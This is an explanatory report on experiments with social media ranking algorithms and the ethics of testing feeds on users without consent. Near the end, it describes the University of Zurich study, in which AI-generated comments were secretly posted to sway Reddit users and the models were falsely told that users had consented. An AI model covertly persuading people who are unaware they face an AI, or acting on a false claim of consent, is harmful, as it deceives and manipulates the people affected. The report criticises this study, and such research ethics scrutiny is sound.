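The algorithm narrowed people's reading. The effect appeared only after a delay, then grew as they kept visiting, and it was largest for those who had read narrowly before the experiment. This is the kind of feedback that Bak-Coleman and colleagues have in mind, and the randomised trial ran long enough to detect it. In an earlier two-week experiment at an online shop, recommendations made individual customers' choices more diverse. The products and algorithms differed, so the length of the trial may not explain the contrast,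 but a two-week test on the German site would probably have missed most of the narrowing.

The trial answers the publisher's question about clicks, and the results favour using both editors and the algorithm. Claussen and colleagues suggest letting editors handle breaking news and new readers, and letting the algorithm handle regular readers whose reading habits it has data on. The trial does not show whether narrower reading changed anyone's politics, or what would happen if every German news site adopted the same system.

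## Feed experiments run without the platform's cooperation

Researchers who can't change a platform's ranking from within have to randomise something else. They can pay people to change a setting, install software that rearranges a feed after the platform delivers it, use automated accounts, or build an imitation platform. On Bluesky, an open social network, they can also replace parts of the software.

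### Paying people to switch feeds

In 2023, X users could choose between two tabs. "For you" showed posts the algorithm picked from across the site, and "Following" was a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each person a tab and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. X played no part in the study, which 4,965 people completed.

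About three-quarters of these people had been using the algorithmic feed, the default. The study therefore contains two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 had to switch to the algorithm. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithm, 1,841 had to switch to the chronological feed. Meta's 2020 trial tested only the switch away from the algorithm.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
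|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the Trump investigations were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All political views combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The effects are in standard deviations. All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant except the last, while none of the effects of switching it off are. Among people who started on the chronological feed, about 25% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

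Party loyalty and hostility between the parties may take longer to change than opinions about the news. A study that measured only affective polarisation would have found no political effect of the algorithm.

Some participants didn't always use their assigned feed, which should weaken the measured effects. In the final survey, 85% reported sticking to it always or most of the time. A few hundred people ran a browser extension that recorded their setting, and 89% of them were on their assigned feed. Gauthier and colleagues also estimated the effects on people who complied, and got similar results.

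Dropouts could distort the results more. If people who disliked conservative posts quit after switching to the algorithm, those who remained would look more conservative even if nobody had changed their mind. About 22% of people assigned to each feed dropped out, but the rate was slightly higher among those who had to switch (22.7%, against 20.9%). The researchers checked whether this mattered using Lee bounds. Suppose 80 of 100 people stay in one group and 78 of 100 in the other. Analysts remove the two most conservative people from the larger group and recompute the effect, then put them back and remove the two most liberal instead. The two results give a range for the true effect, provided that the assignment doesn't make some people more likely to drop out and others less likely. The researchers concluded that uneven dropout does not explain their results.

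### Followed accounts

If switching the algorithm off had undone the effect of switching it on, the combined index of political views would have moved by −0.12. The estimated change was +0.02, with a margin of error that includes a liberal shift of at most about 0.03. The two effects are nearly three standard errors from being equal and opposite, so chance is unlikely to explain the asymmetry.

But the two comparisons involve different people. Random assignment makes each comparison fair, but it does not make the two groups alike. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news than those who had not. The researchers found that the results held when they reweighted the samples to match on such traits, but they accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could matter. People who bother to turn an algorithm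 off may also react more strongly when someone turns it back on.

Another explanation, from Gauthier and colleagues, is that the algorithm changes whom people follow, which fits the idea of hysteresis. The team collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each tab.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
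| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of conservative activists. The number of liberal accounts or news outlets they followed did not increase. After seven weeks, their chronological tab contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than that of people who had never switched, although there had been no such difference before the experiment. A chronological feed shows only followed accounts, so the difference must have come from changes in whom people followed.

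Someone who then turned the algorithm off would keep seeing those accounts. That could explain why turning it off had so little effect on people who had used it for years, since their lists of followed accounts hardly changed during the experiment.

The evidence that the algorithm changes whom people follow is fairly good, though it comes from the 556 chronological-feed users who shared their account names, and the comparison of feeds uses even fewer people. There is less evidence that the new accounts changed anyone's opinions. People might have followed conservative activists because their views had already shifted. A more direct test would switch people to the algorithm for seven weeks, switch them back and see whether their opinions then stayed the same. Many people in the chronological group had probably used the algorithm before, because it was the default, so the experiment may not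 have measured the effect of encountering it for the first time.

The political effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The sample is too small to be sure of this, and the results come from only one platform in the summer of 2023.

A settings experiment works on phones and needs no special software, but it can only compare options that the platform offers. X's two feeds differed in their amounts of news, activism and entertainment, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

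### Rearranging the feed in the browser

A browser extension lets researchers change one kind of content and leave the rest of the feed alone. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment on hostile political posts mentioned earlier, which used a custom extension for Chrome and Edge. The extension intercepts a user's "For you" feed on X, sends it to a server and displays it in a new order. This takes about three seconds when the feed first opens. The control groups had the same delay, so it can't explain any difference between the groups.

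A large language model on the server picked out the political posts and checked each one for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. About one post in ten did before the intervention.

The team ran two experiments in the summer of 2024, each with its own control group. After three days of ordinary use, the extension altered the treatment groups' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts, which raised the number people saw by 23%. Across both experiments, 1,256 people finished.

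| Change to the feed | Change in warmth towards the other party, out of 100 degrees | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.1 | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | −2.5 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Each interval barely excludes zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are much stronger, because if hostile posts had no effect, two independent experiments would both produce significant results in the expected directions only about once in 1,600 tries.

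The two experiments shifted feelings by about the same amount, even though moving hostile posts down in one removed roughly ten of every hundred posts people saw, while the other added only two or three. The intervals are wide enough that this similarity could be due to chance. The added posts may also have been unusually powerful, since the extension chose posts that matched each participant's politics.

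Short surveys inside the feed showed that people who saw fewer hostile posts were less angry and less sad while scrolling. These effects were gone by the day after the study. Most participants (74%) reported no impact on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant effect on engagement and suggest that any effect would be small, but their sample was too small to rule out a large one. People shown more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group, and even this doubling was not statistically significant.

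### Five rankings on three platforms

A much larger experiment used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, followed 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election. They held a competition among researchers to find new ways of ranking posts, chose three of the entries and added two rankings of their own. Each participant had either the ordinary feeds or one of these:

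- Posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning moved up.
- The same posts moved up, and posts with insults or moral outrage moved down.
- Posts that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans replaced some political content.
- Posts that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to value replaced other posts about politics or social issues.
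- News stories on topics that matched the user's interests appeared in the feed, taken from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. The biggest reductions came from the ranking that added news (0.044 standard deviations) and the one that moved insults and outrage down (0.042). The estimates for the other three were also reductions, but they were not statistically significant.

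The team describes the 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier study of X, but the 2.1 degrees is a change in feelings about the other party alone, while the 1.5 degrees also includes participants becoming cooler towards their own party. The effect on feelings about the other party must therefore have been smaller than 1.5 degrees.

These results also conflict less with Meta's trials than they seem to. The trial that reduced like-minded content could not rule out an effect this small, and the best estimate of the effect of leaving Facebook was about the same size. The findings are consistent with the idea that changing a feed for a few months has a small average effect on polarisation, which only some studies are large enough to detect.

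Three of the ten main outcomes the researchers had named in advance changed significantly: polarisation, time on the platforms and users' experiences. If the rankings had no effect, three or more of ten unrelated outcomes would reach significance only about 1% of the time. The polarisation result is less certain on its own. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy or support for partisan violence, and even the ranking that added news did not improve users' knowledge of the news.

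Platforms would care most about the effect on use. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a feed can sometimes become better for society without reducing engagement. But the extension tracked people only on their computers, so some of these changes may reflect time that moved to or from their phones. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes.

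### What an extension cannot reach

Most people use social media mainly on their phones, where these extensions don't work. If someone does four-fifths of their scrolling on a phone, the extension changes only a fifth of what they see, so the measured effects are probably too small.

Requiring a desktop browser also makes recruitment difficult. At one of the two survey companies that supplied participants for the earlier study of X, 4,293 people began the screening task, but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X. Most of the others had a phone or an unsupported browser. Many participants also drop out later. In the larger experiment, 17,095 people installed the extension, but the final survey had only 3,739 responses. The researchers found no difference in dropout between the groups, so the comparison is probably fair, but the evidence on lasting attitudes comes from far fewer than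 17,095 people.

An extension also can't search everything a platform could have shown. To give people more hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that a change to the website can break the software during a study.

Stray and colleagues expect that polarisation would fall more if a platform adopted one of their rankings for everyone, because creators would then have a reason to post more constructively. This is plausible, but their experiment could not test it.

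### Automated accounts

What a person sees on YouTube depends on both the recommender and their own choices, and the effects of the two are mixed together in a log of their viewing. Researchers can separate them with automated accounts, or bots, that choose videos by a fixed rule.

Suppose two bots each watch the same 100 videos that a real person watched, in the same order, so that YouTube has the same information about both. One bot then watches the person's next 50 videos, while the other clicks on the top recommendation 50 times. If 30% of the person's videos are partisan but only 15% of the recommended ones are, the recommender alone would have led this person to fewer partisan videos than they chose themselves. The comparison shows the effect of letting the recommender choose every video, not the effect of using it at all, because the person may have found some of their own 50 videos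 through recommendations.

In 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used "counterfactual bots" to estimate the effect of YouTube's recommender. Gauthier and colleagues list this study among several of YouTube and Google Search that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which algorithms show people mostly what they already agree with.

Researchers can use bots to repeat a test many times under nearly identical conditions, without participants getting bored or dropping out. Bots can show what a recommender offers, but not how it affects people's moods or beliefs. A bot with an unrealistic viewing history may also get recommendations that no real person would. Platforms can block automated accounts, and their terms of service may forbid them.

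Researchers can also use bots as the treatment instead of the subject. Condom-Tibau and colleagues mention an experiment that used Reddit's awards to compare how much bots and humans influence other users. Experiments like this measure real people's reactions, but those people often don't know they are taking part.

### Mock platforms

On a mock platform, researchers choose every post and can record every click. Tools such as Yourfeed provide an imitation feed, so researchers don't have to build their own.

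This makes a mock platform a good place for a first test. Before the experiment on X, some of the same researchers had tried moving antidemocratic posts down a fixed, artificial feed. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduced partisan animosity without making the feed worse to use. The later experiment found an effect in the same direction on people's own feeds, which is a reason to take the mock-feed result seriously.

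Stray and colleagues describe the results from simulated platforms as inconclusive and warn that they may not carry over to ordinary use. People on a mock platform know that they are in a study, and the posts don't come from their friends. Participants also usually have little reason to build a list of accounts to follow, so a short session on an imitation of X would probably have missed the change that Gauthier and colleagues consider most important.

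Mock platforms make interference easier to deal with, because researchers can build several separate copies, each with its own algorithm and users, and compare whole communities. Jason Burton and colleagues changed how an algorithm selected content in a collaborative filtering task, in an experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. The changes affected participants' beliefs, and some alternatives led to more accurate and less polarised ones. Burton and colleagues see this as a reason to explore more kinds of algorithms, though the experiment doesn't show how large the effects would be on a real platform.

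Some researchers also replace the human users with language models. These simulations can be very large, but their results depend on whether the models behave as people would.

### A news service and user-written feeds

Researchers can also run their own service. POPROX has sent news recommendations to real readers since January 2025, and research teams can use it to compare recommenders. As at the German news site, there is little interference between readers unless the recommenders share training data, so an ordinary A/B test is fairly trustworthy. POPROX can't show how a recommender affects friendships, reposts or what creators decide to make.

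Bluesky has all of these, and anyone can build a feed for it. El Malki and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, used this openness to create Bonsai, which lets people describe the feed they want in ordinary language. Suppose someone asks for thoughtful posts from climate policy experts:

1. A language model turns the request into a list of possible sources and rules for what to include or leave out.
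2. Bonsai collects posts from those sources, which can be accounts, hashtags, searches or other feeds.
3. A language model scores each post against the person's stated preferences.
4. Bonsai orders the posts by relevance, recency and popularity, in whatever balance the person chooses.

Bonsai users can inspect and edit the settings at any point. Fifteen Bluesky users tried it over several weeks. They found new content and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, which some enjoyed and others struggled with.

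The study had 15 participants and no control group, so it can't estimate Bonsai's effect on well-being or habits. It does show that outsiders can run a new kind of ranking on a working social network. The next step would be to give Bonsai to a random half of a few thousand volunteers.

For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), a team led by William Brady randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three Bluesky feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first imitated the engagement-based ranking of large platforms, the second was chronological, and the third gave less weight to politically extreme users. Northwestern University (2026), where Brady works, reports that the engagement-based feed amplified toxic and morally charged political posts. The third feed reduced this amplification without making people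 enjoy Bluesky less.

The researchers built their own imitation of an engagement-based feed, so the experiment shows what that kind of ranking does with Bluesky's posts. Facebook's ranking uses far more data and has a different supply of posts, so it could behave differently.

### Replacing parts of Bluesky

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, which keeps people's posts and followed accounts separate from the app they use, so they can change apps without losing their connections. A public stream called the Firehose carries new posts, likes and follows from across the network, which lets researchers observe activity far beyond that of their own participants.

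Condom-Tibau and colleagues identify three components that a researcher can replace:

- The client is the app or website itself. A modified client can change how posts look and record things that the public data leave out, such as how long someone looks at a post.
- A feed generator selects and orders posts. Users can subscribe to several and switch between them.
- A labeler attaches labels such as "spam" to posts or accounts. Each user's settings determine whether the app hides a labelled post, adds a warning or does nothing.

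A replacement feed runs alongside Bluesky's own and affects only people who choose to use it. Researchers therefore have to persuade participants to adopt it, but they can ask for consent at the same time.

As an example, Condom-Tibau and colleagues design an experiment to test whether warning labels make people less likely to share misinformation. They describe each stage but have not run the experiment.

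The researchers first decide which outcomes to measure, how long the study will run and how many participants it needs. They also get ethical approval and register their plan. Next, they build a labeler that reads Bluesky's Firehose and tags posts it classifies as misinformation. They also modify a copy of Bluesky's app to show warnings on the tagged posts to the treatment group and hide them from the control group. Before distributing the app, they must remove Bluesky's branding and redirect crash reports and usage data to their own servers.

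Participants give consent, fill in a questionnaire and install the app. During the study, the researchers combine Bluesky's public records with the app's log of what people saw, how long they looked and what they tried to repost. At the end, they tell participants what the study was about, deal with any requests for data and publish the code.

Both versions of the app receive the same tags, so the researchers know which posts in the control group would have carried a warning. They can compare how people treat similar posts with and without a warning. If warnings drive people off the app, though, the two groups will see different numbers of tagged posts, so the researchers should also compare total reposts per person.

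Suppose people normally repost 1% of the misinformation they see, and a warning cuts this to 0.8%. Each group then needs about 40,000 views of tagged posts, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes. If people see three such posts a day, 500 people per group would provide 42,000 views in four weeks. In practice, the study would need more people, because a few users do much of the reposting and views by the same person are not independent.

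The design also protects people who never agreed to take part. When a participant reposts misinformation, the app appears to share it but does not. Posts that participants write during the study are invisible to anyone outside it. These safeguards limit harm and spillover, but they make the experience less realistic. Participants who post for a month without hearing from their usual friends will probably notice. This makes the example more like a mock platform than the general approach requires, since an experiment that changed only the feed generator could leave people's posts alone.

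Condom-Tibau and colleagues accept that these experiments take a lot of engineering, and that participants recruited from elsewhere may be unfamiliar with Bluesky and unlike its usual users. Spillover remains a problem whenever participants interact with the rest of the network. The network's openness could also disappear, because it depends largely on one company that runs servers and develops the protocol, although other groups have begun to build their own.

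The table compares these methods with trials that a platform runs itself. The numbers of participants come from the largest examples described here.

| Method | Realism | Control over the feed | Scale | Works on phones? | Independence from the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-run trial | High | Anything the company allows | About 23,000 in Meta's Facebook feed trials | Yes | Low |
| User settings | High | Only the options on offer | 4,965 | Yes | Fairly high, but the company can change or remove the setting |
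| Browser extension | Fairly high, on desktop only | Can reorder, remove or add posts | 9,386 | No | Medium, because site changes can break it |
| Automated accounts | Real recommender, but no real user | Only what the bot does | As many accounts as the platform tolerates | Possible, but harder | Medium, because the company can block them |
| Mock platform | Low | Complete | As many people as researchers can recruit | Yes, if built for them | High |
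| POPROX | High for news, with no social network | Choice and order of stories | Limited to its readers | Yes | High |
| Bluesky | High, on a smaller network | Client, feed and labels | 2,000 | Yes | Medium, because it relies on Bluesky's systems and rules |

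## Consent, cost and commercial incentives as barriers

The people who switched feeds on X or installed a browser extension had agreed to take part in a study, but people in a company's own A/B tests usually don't know they are in one. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that people in such tests have none of the usual protections for research participants, though it considers the risk minimal in most tests, which compare things like messages and formats. Objections are much stronger when a test might affect people's moods, beliefs or safety.

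### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from a random sample of people who used it in English. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), who worked at Facebook and Cornell University, wanted to find out whether people pick up emotions from their friends' posts. They ran two parallel experiments on 689,003 users, one hiding some positive posts and the other hiding some negative ones.

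A post counted as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. Each time a feed loaded, the system left out each such post with a probability of between 10% and 90%, depending on the user's ID. Users could still find the omitted posts on their friends' pages. There were about twice as many positive posts (46.8%) as negative ones (22.4%), so each experiment had a separate control group, whose feeds left out the same share of posts at random.

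| Posts hidden | Change in positive words people wrote | Change in negative words people wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 points | +0.04 points |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points |

The changes are measured in percentage points of all the words people wrote. The largest is a drop of one positive word in every thousand words, or about 0.02 standard deviations.

Kramer and colleagues took this as evidence that emotions spread online. But their software only counted words, so "I am not happy" would have counted as positive. People may also match the tone of their feed without feeling any different. The researchers point out that copying would not make people write more negative words when positive posts disappear. They also argue that tiny effects matter on Facebook, where even the smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early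 2013.

The paper drew widespread criticism, mostly about consent. It stated that everyone who joins Facebook gives informed consent by accepting its Data Use Policy. Within weeks the journal, PNAS, published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). In it, the editor-in-chief defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

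No ethics board had to approve Facebook's experiment. Cornell's board decided that its rules didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook didn't have to follow the US federal rules on human research.

### Terms of service and untested changes

Someone who accepted Facebook's terms in 2008 could not have known about a study in 2012, so they could not refuse to take part. The bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants are providing a service, so researchers must tell them about the risks, even low ones. A small average effect doesn't remove this duty, because some people may react much more strongly than others. Facebook's only stated requirement for inclusion was that people used the site in English, which would not have excluded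 someone with depression.

Defenders of these experiments usually reply that companies impose untested changes on people all the time. Facebook's ranking hides posts from everyone every day. If the company had decided that its feed was too gloomy and hidden negative posts from all its users, it would not have asked for their consent, and it would have learned much less about the effects. *Terracotta*, a paper about experiments in education, makes the same argument about teachers. A teacher who tries a new method on a whole class exposes students to the same risk of a worse lesson as an experiment would, but has no comparison group.

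This is a good reply when the company could reasonably launch either version, because users might have been given either one anyway. It is a weaker defence of testing a version that nobody would want to launch, such as a feed with many of the cheerful posts removed. It also doesn't justify lying to users, as the dating site OkCupid did when it told some of them that they were a better or worse match than its algorithm had calculated.

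Companies could avoid some of these problems by comparing people who chose different settings for themselves. But Milli and colleagues found in their study of Twitter that such comparisons can even show an effect in the wrong direction.

### Do people object to experiments as such?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people dislike experiments even when they accept both options. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director would print a checklist on doctors' badges, and others that the director would put it on posters. A third group read that the director would randomly assign patients to one or the other to see which worked better.

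The badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74 on a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The team found a similar pattern in most of its 16 studies, which had 5,873 participants and covered subjects from retirement plans to self-driving cars. In the four studies where the team analysed people's comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained about a lack of consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked for consent in that case either.

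Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation for why more people object to an experiment than to either policy it compares. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30% of people, but an experiment that randomly serves one or the other is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody objects to experiments in general. A fair test of whether people dislike experiments themselves would therefore compare each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they like less.

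Participants in the original studies each rated only one option, so the critics used new data on how people's ratings of two policies are related to estimate how the experiment compared with the less popular policy. For seven of the nine scenarios, the experiment's average rating was 3.48 and the less popular policy's was 3.44, which suggests no aversion to experiments. The critics' objection to the hospital scenario was that only the people who read about the experiment learned that the director had two ways to save lives and was giving each patient just one.

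Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate all three options. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored significantly lower on average than the policy each person liked less. But across the scenarios, 44% of people ranked the experiment worst and 37% ranked it best.

Later studies have not settled how general this aversion is. Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis ran seven studies with different wording and participants from several Western countries. They found aversion only when they copied an original study exactly, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that long descriptions may have made participants in the new studies pay less attention, which would hide a real aversion. *Aversion to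 pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, by Vogt, Heck and colleagues, found that 28% to 57% of people rated a medical experiment below both options being compared, depending on the scenario, while 6% to 35% rated it above both.

These studies suggest that many people dislike some experiments just because they are experiments, but their reactions depend on the details. None of the original nine scenarios involved a social media feed. The closest real case may be Pearson Education, which faced public criticism for randomly varying the encouraging messages in its teaching software. Students who saw no encouragement attempted more problems.

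A company that expects complaints about experiments might stop running them or run them secretly. Michelle Meyer argues in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that without experiments, decisions rest on the intuitions of whoever is in charge.

### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Outside researchers can also experiment on people without asking them. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-generated comments there to see whether a language model could change people's minds. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and told the community in April.

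The researchers argued that asking for consent beforehand was impractical. This was a real problem, because people may well react differently if they know they are debating with an AI. But the team also falsely told the models that the forum's users had given informed consent, according to iAfrica.

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers* reports that the committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers didn't follow the recommendations. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the university promised stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts.

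A draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people marked their view as changed. The researchers had deceived the forum's users, and after the criticism they decided not to publish, so other researchers may never be able to check the full results.

The argument about untested changes doesn't justify the Reddit study, because the researchers exposed people to undisclosed AI comments that the platform wasn't planning to show them. Other people may already be running similar bots in secret, which makes the question important but doesn't give a university permission to do the same. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the study unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, while defending experiments that are open about what they do. The browser-extension trials show that researchers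 can study feeds with consent, although volunteers may differ from other users.

### What a test costs

A company loses money whenever some of its users are on a less profitable version of its platform. For example, a hypothetical platform has 100 million users who each bring in $50 a year, and it keeps 1% of them on an old feed that earns 2% less per user. This costs $1 million a year out of $5 billion in revenue. Maintaining the old feed could easily cost another $1 million.

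The loss grows with the size of the group. A company may also be unwilling to create large treatment groups because it wants all its users to have the same experience, as *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* points out.

Measuring slow outcomes can mean following people for a year, during which a team could run 26 two-week tests one after another. By the end of that year, engineers may have replaced the ranking policy that the team set out to study.

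A test needs even more users when the outcome is measured by survey and the company cares about a small part of its audience. If 1% of people respond, a platform needs 4 million users per test group to detect a one-point change. If teenagers make up 5% of users, detecting the same change among them would take 80 million users per test group, unless the platform invited only teenagers to take the survey.

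Researchers get answers much faster when they pay participants. In the trial where people left Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election, the payments promised to people in the final samples total about $2.1 million. Few university departments could afford that, but Meta easily could. Cost is therefore a good explanation for the shortage of large independent experiments, but a much weaker one for why the biggest companies rarely publish tests of whether their products harm people.

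### When a company is better off not knowing

A company that can be sued may not benefit from learning what its recommender system does, because a test that finds harm also creates evidence that the company knew about it. This would be an exception to the general rule that information helps a decision-maker, who can always ignore it.

Suppose a feature earns $100 million and has a 30% chance of doing $500 million of harm to users. If the feature is harmful and the company never tested it, the company expects to pay only $20 million in damages, because nobody can show that it knew about the harm. Its expected profit without a test is 100 − 0.3 × 20 = $94 million. With a test, it would drop a harmful feature to avoid much larger damages, so its expected profit is 0.7 × 100 = $70 million. The company is $24 million better off not testing, even though a test would spare users an expected $150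 million of harm.

The result depends on who pays for the harm. If the company had to pay for all of it, whether or not the company had known, it would expect to lose $50 million without a test, and testing would be more profitable. Companies have other reasons to look for harm, since unhappy users may leave and some problems are cheap to fix. Even so, a company that studies its users' well-being gives its critics more to quote than one that doesn't.

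Competition adds to the problem, because a company that makes its app less absorbing may lose users to rivals. Meta's recent settlement with nearly every US state over the safety of young users partly reflects this. Meta agreed to change its platforms and pay up to $18 billion, but $5.3 billion of that depends on whether TikTok and Snap commit to similar changes and payments, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026).

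### Project Daisy: hiding likes on Instagram

In 2019 Instagram began to test hiding the number of likes on posts, in a plan known internally as Project Daisy. It hoped people would compare themselves with others less. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on leaked company documents about the results. In a 2020 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg, staff wrote that they had seen no change in overall measures of well-being. Executives still expected the press and parents to see a launch as a sign that Instagram cared about its users. In May 2021 Instagram gave users the option to hide likes but left the counts visible by default.

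In a court brief that became public in November 2025, plaintiffs suing Meta allege that hiding likes made people less likely to feel worse about themselves, and that Meta backed away from the change after further tests showed that it hurt the business, including advertising revenue. But Meta's public explanation in 2021 was that the change had made less difference than it hoped, and that some people liked it while others were annoyed.

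Both accounts of the results could be true, because a change can reduce one kind of unpleasant comparison without measurably improving well-being overall. The leaked presentation shows that Meta had an experimental result that made the feature look less useful than its publicity suggested, but not why the company kept likes visible by default. That choice mattered because, as Milli and colleagues note, most users never change a default setting.

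### Project Mercury: a week without Facebook

The same court brief describes a 2020 study called Project Mercury, which Meta ran with the survey company Nielsen. According to internal documents quoted in the brief, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

The plaintiffs allege that Meta then cancelled further work and hid the finding, although some of its own researchers thought the effect was causal. When Reuters reported the claims, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs relied on selective quotations.

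The quotations are evidence of what the study found, but lawyers chose them to support a case, and they don't establish why Meta stopped the study. Meta's criticism of the method has some basis, since people who leave Facebook know they have left. Anyone who expects to feel better after a break may report feeling better, regardless of the app's effect on them. But every study of this kind has this problem, and Meta could have foreseen it before seeing any results. Meta could also have published the finding along with its doubts.

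Some such evidence from Meta is public. A 2025 paper from its partnership with academics on the 2020 election reported that people who left Facebook for six weeks felt slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. But Meta had no power to block publication in that project.

### TikTok's control groups

New York's lawsuit against TikTok includes allegations about two kinds of test. One began in 2021, when TikTok introduced a new safety feature but withheld it from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, to see whether the feature reduced the time people spent on the app. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, that Bloomberg had found this in a confidential company document. One of the affected users was a teenage boy who died by suicide. According to the lawsuit, internal reviews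 found he had seen an "onslaught" of content about suicide and self-harm.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, alleges that TikTok made the app less safe by design for people in control groups. In a court filing, TikTok confirmed that some users in its tests may keep "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. It says that, like most companies, it tests new features to understand how they work.

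The document supports the claim that TikTok withheld the feature and measured its effect on time. Nobody can tell from one death whether the feature would have changed what happened, but the ethical problem doesn't depend on that. Meyer and colleagues, who defend many experiments, accept that researchers should not randomly give people a treatment already known to be worse than the available alternative. If TikTok had good reason to believe that the feature protected people, it could not justify withholding the feature just to measure the loss in viewing time. Otherwise, a control group was reasonable, but the test should also have measured harm and stopped early if the benefit was clear.

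The other claim became public on 7 October 2026 and concerns Algo Refresh, a tool for resetting recommendations. Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, reports the state's allegation that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including children, a version that did nothing, while they thought they had reset their feeds. TikTok allegedly compared their time on the site and advertising revenue with those of users who had the working tool.

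The lawsuit quotes an internal chat in which a product manager objected that Algo Refresh was about transparency and control, and that "A placebo group completely conflicts with that." TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations in court. In its statement about testing new features, it neither confirmed nor specifically denied the placebo groups. The public evidence for the placebo groups is therefore weaker than for the 2021 test, since it consists of the state's complaint and the passages quoted there.

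People who press a reset button may behave differently because they feel in control, and a placebo button lets researchers separate that effect from the effect of the new recommendations. But these people had asked for help avoiding content they didn't want, and the placebo misled them about whether they had received it.

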